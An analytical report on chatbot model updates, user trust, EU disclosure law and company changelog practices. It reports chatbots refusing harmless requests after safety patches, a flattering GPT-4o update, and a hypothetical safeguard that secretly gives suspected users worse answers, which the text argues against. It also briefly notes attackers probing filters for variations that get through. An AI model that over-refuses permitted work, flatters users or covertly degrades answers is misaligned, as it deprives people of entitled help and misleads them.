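Wu's figures are the closest to direct evidence about trust in OpenAI. Posts about the company's response, its openness and users' trust in it made up 15.3% of the total, more than any other subject. But this measures how often people discussed the matter, not how many stopped trusting OpenAI. Much of the "trust" among the reasons for keeping GPT-4o was trust in the model, and greater trust in the model could lead a user to trust OpenAI less.

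The Reddit data have a similar limitation. Posts about trust and reliability became less common after GPT-5.1, possibly because confidence had returned. They also became less common when GPT-4o first came out, but that was because people were discussing its voice features and who could get them.

Experiments on other AI systems measure trust more directly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews several, including one by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it perform worse. This is a reason not to treat trust as good in itself, since a company could keep its users' trust by hiding the damage. The review also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling people a model had been updated could help repair trust after the model had failed. These findings concern performance, so they may not apply when an AI companion becomes colder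 towards its users.

There is good evidence that the changes to Replika and GPT-4o worsened users' mood. The evidence of lasting damage to trust is weak, because none of the studies measured the same people's willingness to rely on the company both before and after the change.

### Does notice or choice help?

To test the effect of choice, De Freitas and colleagues told half the participants in their experiment with the cold companion that they could return to the original. The table shows the average mourning participants expected to feel, out of 100.

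| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced expected mourning for the cold companion by about a quarter, but left it far higher than if nothing had changed. It also slightly increased mourning when the companion stayed the same. The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder whether the update had a hidden effect. A company that wants to reassure users may therefore do better to offer a way back only after a change they would notice.

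Having no choice seems to affect protest more than grief. In Lai's study, 52% of posts with words like "forced" or "imposed" contained demands about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The rate of grief and attachment was about 13% in both groups. Only 31 posts used the strongest words, so the difference is suggestive at best, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". But the difference fits the common experience that people resent an imposed change even when they can live with the result.

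The evidence on notice is weaker still. OpenAI gave users no transition period in August 2025 and 15 days in February 2026, yet posting in Wu's sample peaked around the February retirement, which users had time to organise against. The comparison isn't a fair test of notice, though, because OpenAI reversed the first removal within days and users had reason to think the second was final. Replika's update came without warning and caused a larger rise in negative posts than GPT-5 did, but Replika's users also had closer relationships to lose.

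Researchers have suggested gentler ways to end or change a model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise keeping established models available during a transition where possible, and Naito recommends gradual rollouts with a short period when both versions run side by side. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had designed a deliberate ending for relationships with its AI. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, the paper's proposals include advance notice, readable chat exports, and a "sunset mode" that winds a companion down gradually. Nobody has yet tested whether these proposals help.

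A company can't use most of these methods if the old version is dangerous. It can sometimes keep the old version for users who aren't at risk from it, as Luka did for its existing users, or let users adjust the new version's warmth, as OpenAI does. But Luka waited seven weeks to offer the old version, and OpenAI's settings did not satisfy the people who were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026.

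Naito also warns that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes harder, so a company may put off a patch it knows it should make. If so, the best time to correct a model's personality is before people get used to it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but by August some users had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year.

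## What users must be told about an update

When a chatbot turns colder or starts refusing requests it used to fulfill, users usually can't tell whether the company intended the change. Since 27 September 2026, EU law has at least required companies to tell consumers if an update will make a service worse to use.

### Two EU bans

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) extended the European Union's blacklist of unfair commercial practices. Under the directive, traders may not withhold from consumers the fact that a software update will harm their use of a digital service, or present an update as necessary when it only enhances features.

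According to recital 17 in the preamble, the withholding ban covers security updates as well as functionality updates. A company therefore can't justify keeping quiet about a patch's side effects by saying the patch was for safety. The ban also has no exception for minor harm, whereas Article 19 requires advance notice and a right to leave only when a change does more than minor harm.

Blacklisting makes the bans easier to enforce. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that authorities don't have to prove that a blacklisted practice affected consumers' decisions. For most other misleading practices, they must show that the practice was likely to make the average consumer choose differently. A company that hides a patch's side effects can't defend itself by arguing that its subscribers would have stayed anyway.

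The bans also protect only consumers, and they regulate how a company presents a product, not what the product does. A company that openly announces a bad filter has complied with the ban on withholding information, whatever its contract requires. The bans work through national law, which EU countries had until March 2026 to pass, but in June the Commission described that work as still under way. A consumer in a country that is late generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

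Companies have little official guidance either. In its document, the Commission answers 21 questions, most about environmental claims and none about the two update bans.

Lawmakers chose broader wording than the technology industry had wanted. *Empowering Consumers Directive* (2023), a position paper from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that companies should have to give notice only when an update harmed a product's durability. That rule would hardly have applied to chatbots, since a new filter doesn't make a chatbot less durable.

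### Applying the bans to a refusal patch

Suppose a company adds a classifier to stop its chatbot from helping people make poisons. In the company's tests, the patched chatbot also refuses 3% of harmless questions about medicines. The company knows this before release, so under the withholding ban it has to tell consumers.

The ban seems to cover chatbot updates even though subscribers aren't invited to install them, because it expressly names digital services, which companies often update on their own servers. A company might object that the ban assumes a choice, since the only example in recital 17 is a phone owner whom a company invites to install an update. But chatbot subscribers can still choose whether to keep paying.

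Unforeseen side effects are a harder case, because a company can't withhold information it doesn't have. But the blacklist also covers conduct after a sale, so if complaints reveal the problem a week later, continued silence becomes hard to defend. A company also shouldn't be excused because it never tested harmless prompts, since under recital 17 the developer of an update is generally expected to know its effects.

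The ban doesn't prescribe the notice's form or timing. In this example, two sentences would probably be enough, one saying that the chatbot now refuses requests about making poisons and another saying that it may also refuse some ordinary questions about medicines. It is less certain whether the company could post them only on a release-notes page that few subscribers visit.

The ban on calling an update necessary when it only enhances functions will rarely affect a refusal patch, which removes them. It would stop a company from describing a chattier personality as a required safety fix. The word "only" makes the ban easy to avoid, though, since a company can include one real repair in the same release.

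This is the closest EU law comes to regulating the label "bug fix", and it targets improvements that companies present as repairs. Chatbot users more often complain that a company has presented a loss as an improvement. If a company made a cut to save computing power and falsely said it was for safety, authorities would have to use the general rules on misleading statements.

EU law also lets consumers claim compensation for an unfair practice and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. A subscriber would have to show a loss from not being told about the patch, separate from any loss the patch itself caused. She might be able to if she had renewed for a year just after the company tightened the filter.

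### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act has its own disclosure rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that shows providers how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the Code, a change to a model can require three kinds of document.

| Document | When the provider updates it | Who sees it |
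|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | When relevant information changes, including for a new version of the same model; the provider keeps old versions for ten years | The AI Office on request, and businesses that build on the model, which get the part meant for them |
| Safety report, for models with systemic risk | When something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training or new tools; before release if the provider makes the change deliberately | The AI Office |
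| Public summary of the safety report | When publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Anyone, with sensitive details removed |

An ordinary subscriber sees only the public summary, if there is one. She can't request the documentation, but a business that builds an app on the model can.

Like SB 53, the Code focuses more on danger than on lost functions, so a patch that adds refusals seldom requires a new safety report. The new refusals could still be a change relevant to the documentation, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that rules of this kind often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a company must disclose one.

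### What nine companies disclose

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what companies disclose about changes to their models. It covers nine companies that sell developers access to models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each company, one person answered 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Every score has a source, with more than 270 pieces of evidence in all. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

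The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. These totals are only a rough guide to what users learn, because a company can earn up to 12 points for its retirement policies but just one for disclosing changes that affect safety. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
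| Describes changes in existing models' behaviour as well as launches | 3 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model it serves to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The paper also gives the number that describe behaviour changes as four, so that count is uncertain by one. Chatbot subscribers are told less than developers. Of the seven companies that also run a chatbot, only Mistral lists chatbot changes in its developer changelog.

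The last row of the table means that nobody outside a company can confirm that its published safety results describe the model people are using. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't link that name to either of these. Anthropic does better by stating that it tested the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7, but outsiders have to trust that the same snapshot, with the same filters, answers their requests.

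A better system is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes if they do. An evaluator can record the hash and later check that she is using the version she tested. A hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a new classifier, so a company would need to hash its filters and system prompt too.

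Contracts are another obstacle because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either outright or through bans on competing uses that could plausibly cover it. Cohere has the second-highest disclosure score, but its terms prohibit benchmarking.

The scorecard's main weakness is that one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. This gap matters more for the totals than for the zeros, because a single counterexample would have disproved a zero. The researchers consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before the EU bans applied, so some companies may have improved since.

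### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model fully again |
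| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large set of prompts, under the same name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar part | Record the change in a log within a fixed time |

The triggers don't depend on what the company calls its change. OpenAI's deliberate and accidental cuts to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time would both have set off the component trigger, because the researchers' list of parts includes the amount of computing a model may use for an answer. Users of both settings could then have looked up an entry.

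Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 would also have set off the component trigger, and perhaps the capability trigger if refusals rose enough. But a full evaluation could delay an urgent patch, so a sensible version of the rule would let a company add refusals immediately and test the model afterwards.

The component trigger has the opposite problem. It has no minimum size, so correcting a typo in a system prompt would count as much as a new router. The researchers offer numerical thresholds for the triggers only as illustrations, and they concede that a company could keep its model's answers to the test prompts stable while the model's other behavior drifted. They would let outsiders test with prompts that the company hasn't seen, and would protect good-faith benchmarking from restrictive terms.

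### OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats

A company can announce a change and still surprise its users, as OpenAI did with its safety router, which can move a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model that the user didn't choose. Wu dates the announcement to 2 September 2025. OpenAI promised to begin routing soon but gave no start date.

Later that month, people using GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing the router. He said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

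A user therefore had to suspect a switch before she could find out about it. Fable 5's users, by contrast, see a notice when Opus 4.8 answers instead.

OpenAI had described the router 25 days before Turley's post, but Abraham and Bucknall count a change as disclosed only if the company links it to a particular version and an effective date. By that standard, the router was a silent update when it started. The standard is reasonable here because a promise to make a change soon doesn't help users work out why this evening's conversation feels different.

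If the withholding ban had already applied, OpenAI might have argued that it had nothing negative to disclose, because it expected the reasoning model to give people in distress better answers. A user who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o would have disagreed. Recital 17 supports her view, since it requires disclosure of the harm a security update does even when the update also makes the product safer.

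Users often cannot identify the change that affected them. On OpenAI's community forum, a Plus subscriber complained that dramatic scenes for a long creative project had worked until a few days earlier, but ChatGPT now refused almost all of them. The cause could have been the router, a stricter classifier or new training, and the subscriber had no way to tell which.

### Reports of stricter filters in Gemini

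In September 2026 an anonymous blog claimed that Google had sharply tightened the filters in its Gemini app without announcing it. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) traces the complaints to an app update of about 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users reportedly found that Gemini refused harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86.

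This is weak evidence that Google changed a filter. The blog post relies on forum complaints and an app-tracking site. It dates one forum post to both 9 August and 9 September, and the second date is a day after the blog post was published. A falling rating shows that users were unhappy but doesn't show why.

Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app list new models and features from September 2025 to July 2026, but no change to a safety filter. Either Google changed no filter in those ten months or, more likely, it doesn't use that page to announce such changes.

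The evidence is better for an earlier change in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users describe the change first-hand and date it to about 11 March 2026. When a filter interrupted a reply, the site used to leave the text written so far on the screen, but after the change it removed the whole reply. One user reported that a description of a baby eating ice cream had set off the filter. Another, who used the site to analyse articles and subtitles for work, kept losing long answers halfway through.

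Someone in the thread asked, "Is this intended? Or is this a bug?" Twenty-four days after the first post, users were still leaving daily reminders for a Google employee. One user thought it was a coding error, because AI Studio had had other serious bugs in recent weeks, while another doubted that it was an accident. We can't tell from the thread how often the filter misfired, since everyone in it was annoyed enough to post. But users who agreed on what had changed still disagreed about whether it was a bug, and Google could have settled that by saying in one sentence whether the change was intended.

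Google left a similar question open in 2025. Techzine reported that a developer named Darcy, whose app served survivors of abuse, wanted Google to restore settings that had let Gemini handle sensitive material with the user's consent. Google had confirmed that it knew of the problem but had not explained it.

Google does give users notice of some losses. *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* explained which models people on Google's cheaper plans could use after a change in October 2026. It gave 9 October as the starting date for people without a subscription and told AI Plus subscribers to expect an email with theirs. Google can give the same kind of notice for a stricter filter as it did for this commercial restriction.

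### Does describing a patch help attackers?

Companies have a serious reason to say little about safety patches. Someone who knows which trick a filter blocks, or how the filter recognises it, can look for a variation that gets through. Attackers already do something similar with ordinary software. They compare a patched program with the unpatched version to find the weakness, then attack people who haven't installed the patch.

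A notice can avoid most of this risk by describing a patch's effect but not its mechanism. If a company announces that its model now refuses more questions about network security, including some harmless ones, a programmer can understand why her debugging request failed, while an attacker learns little more than he would from his first refusal. The risk is also smaller than with ordinary software, because a company patches a hosted model for everyone at once and leaves no unpatched users to attack.

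When Anthropic announced the new Fable 5 filter, it told users that routine coding and debugging would suffer, which was what they most needed to know. The Code of Practice makes a similar compromise by letting companies leave details out of their public summaries if publishing them would weaken a safeguard.

The timing of the notice is a bigger problem than its content. A company that announces on Monday that its chatbot will stop answering certain questions on Friday gives attackers four days to ask them. It would be better to publish the notice when the patch takes effect. The withholding ban seems to allow this, but Article 19 may require earlier notice if the patch restricts more than is needed for conformity.

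Too much detail in an update notice can also be dangerous. A list of every blocked subject, with a refusal rate for each, would help an attacker find the edges of the filter. Naming the broad category is enough for most users.

The objection is strongest for safeguards that work only while they are secret. Suppose a company suspects that someone is building a weapon and makes its model give that person subtly worse answers instead of refusing. The company can't disclose this effect without defeating the safeguard. But the filter will sometimes flag innocent people, who will then rely on bad answers without knowing it. An open refusal would usually protect the public about as well without misleading anyone. The withholding ban has no exception for secret safeguards, so a company would struggle to justify using one like this on consumers in the EU.

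DIGITALEUROPE also objected that warnings might discourage people from installing security updates, giving the example of battery software that prevents fires. The concern is reasonable for phones, since some Pixel 4a owners blocked their update after Google warned of shorter battery life. It doesn't apply to chatbots, because their users can't decline a patch.

### Too many notices

People stop reading notices when they receive too many. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed clauses in its terms, including one that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The study tested long legal terms rather than short update notices, but a monthly email from a chatbot company probably wouldn't get much more attention.

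Suppose a company makes 12 safety patches a year, each of which noticeably affects 2% of its subscribers. If it emails everyone about every patch, the average subscriber receives 12 emails a year, but only about one every four years concerns her. She could sensibly stop opening them and then miss the one that matters. The withholding ban could make this worse because it has no exception for minor harm, so a cautious company may protect itself by attaching the same vague warning to every update, without giving users any useful information.

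A public log avoids the problem because users can ignore it until they notice a change. It is the right place to record the small alterations that would set off Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger. A dated entry would have given AI Studio's users the answer they spent more than three weeks asking for.

For a new refusal, a message in the conversation works better still, because only the people whose requests the model refuses will see it. But this doesn't help when an update causes no visible failure, such as when a companion app becomes less affectionate, so those users need an email. People who are about to lose one of a product's main uses need one too.

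The company could also email only the subscribers who had recently made the kind of request that a patch affects. In the example above, the average subscriber would then get about one email every four years. But the company would have to search subscribers' past conversations to find the right people, and some subscribers would mind that more than an unnecessary email.
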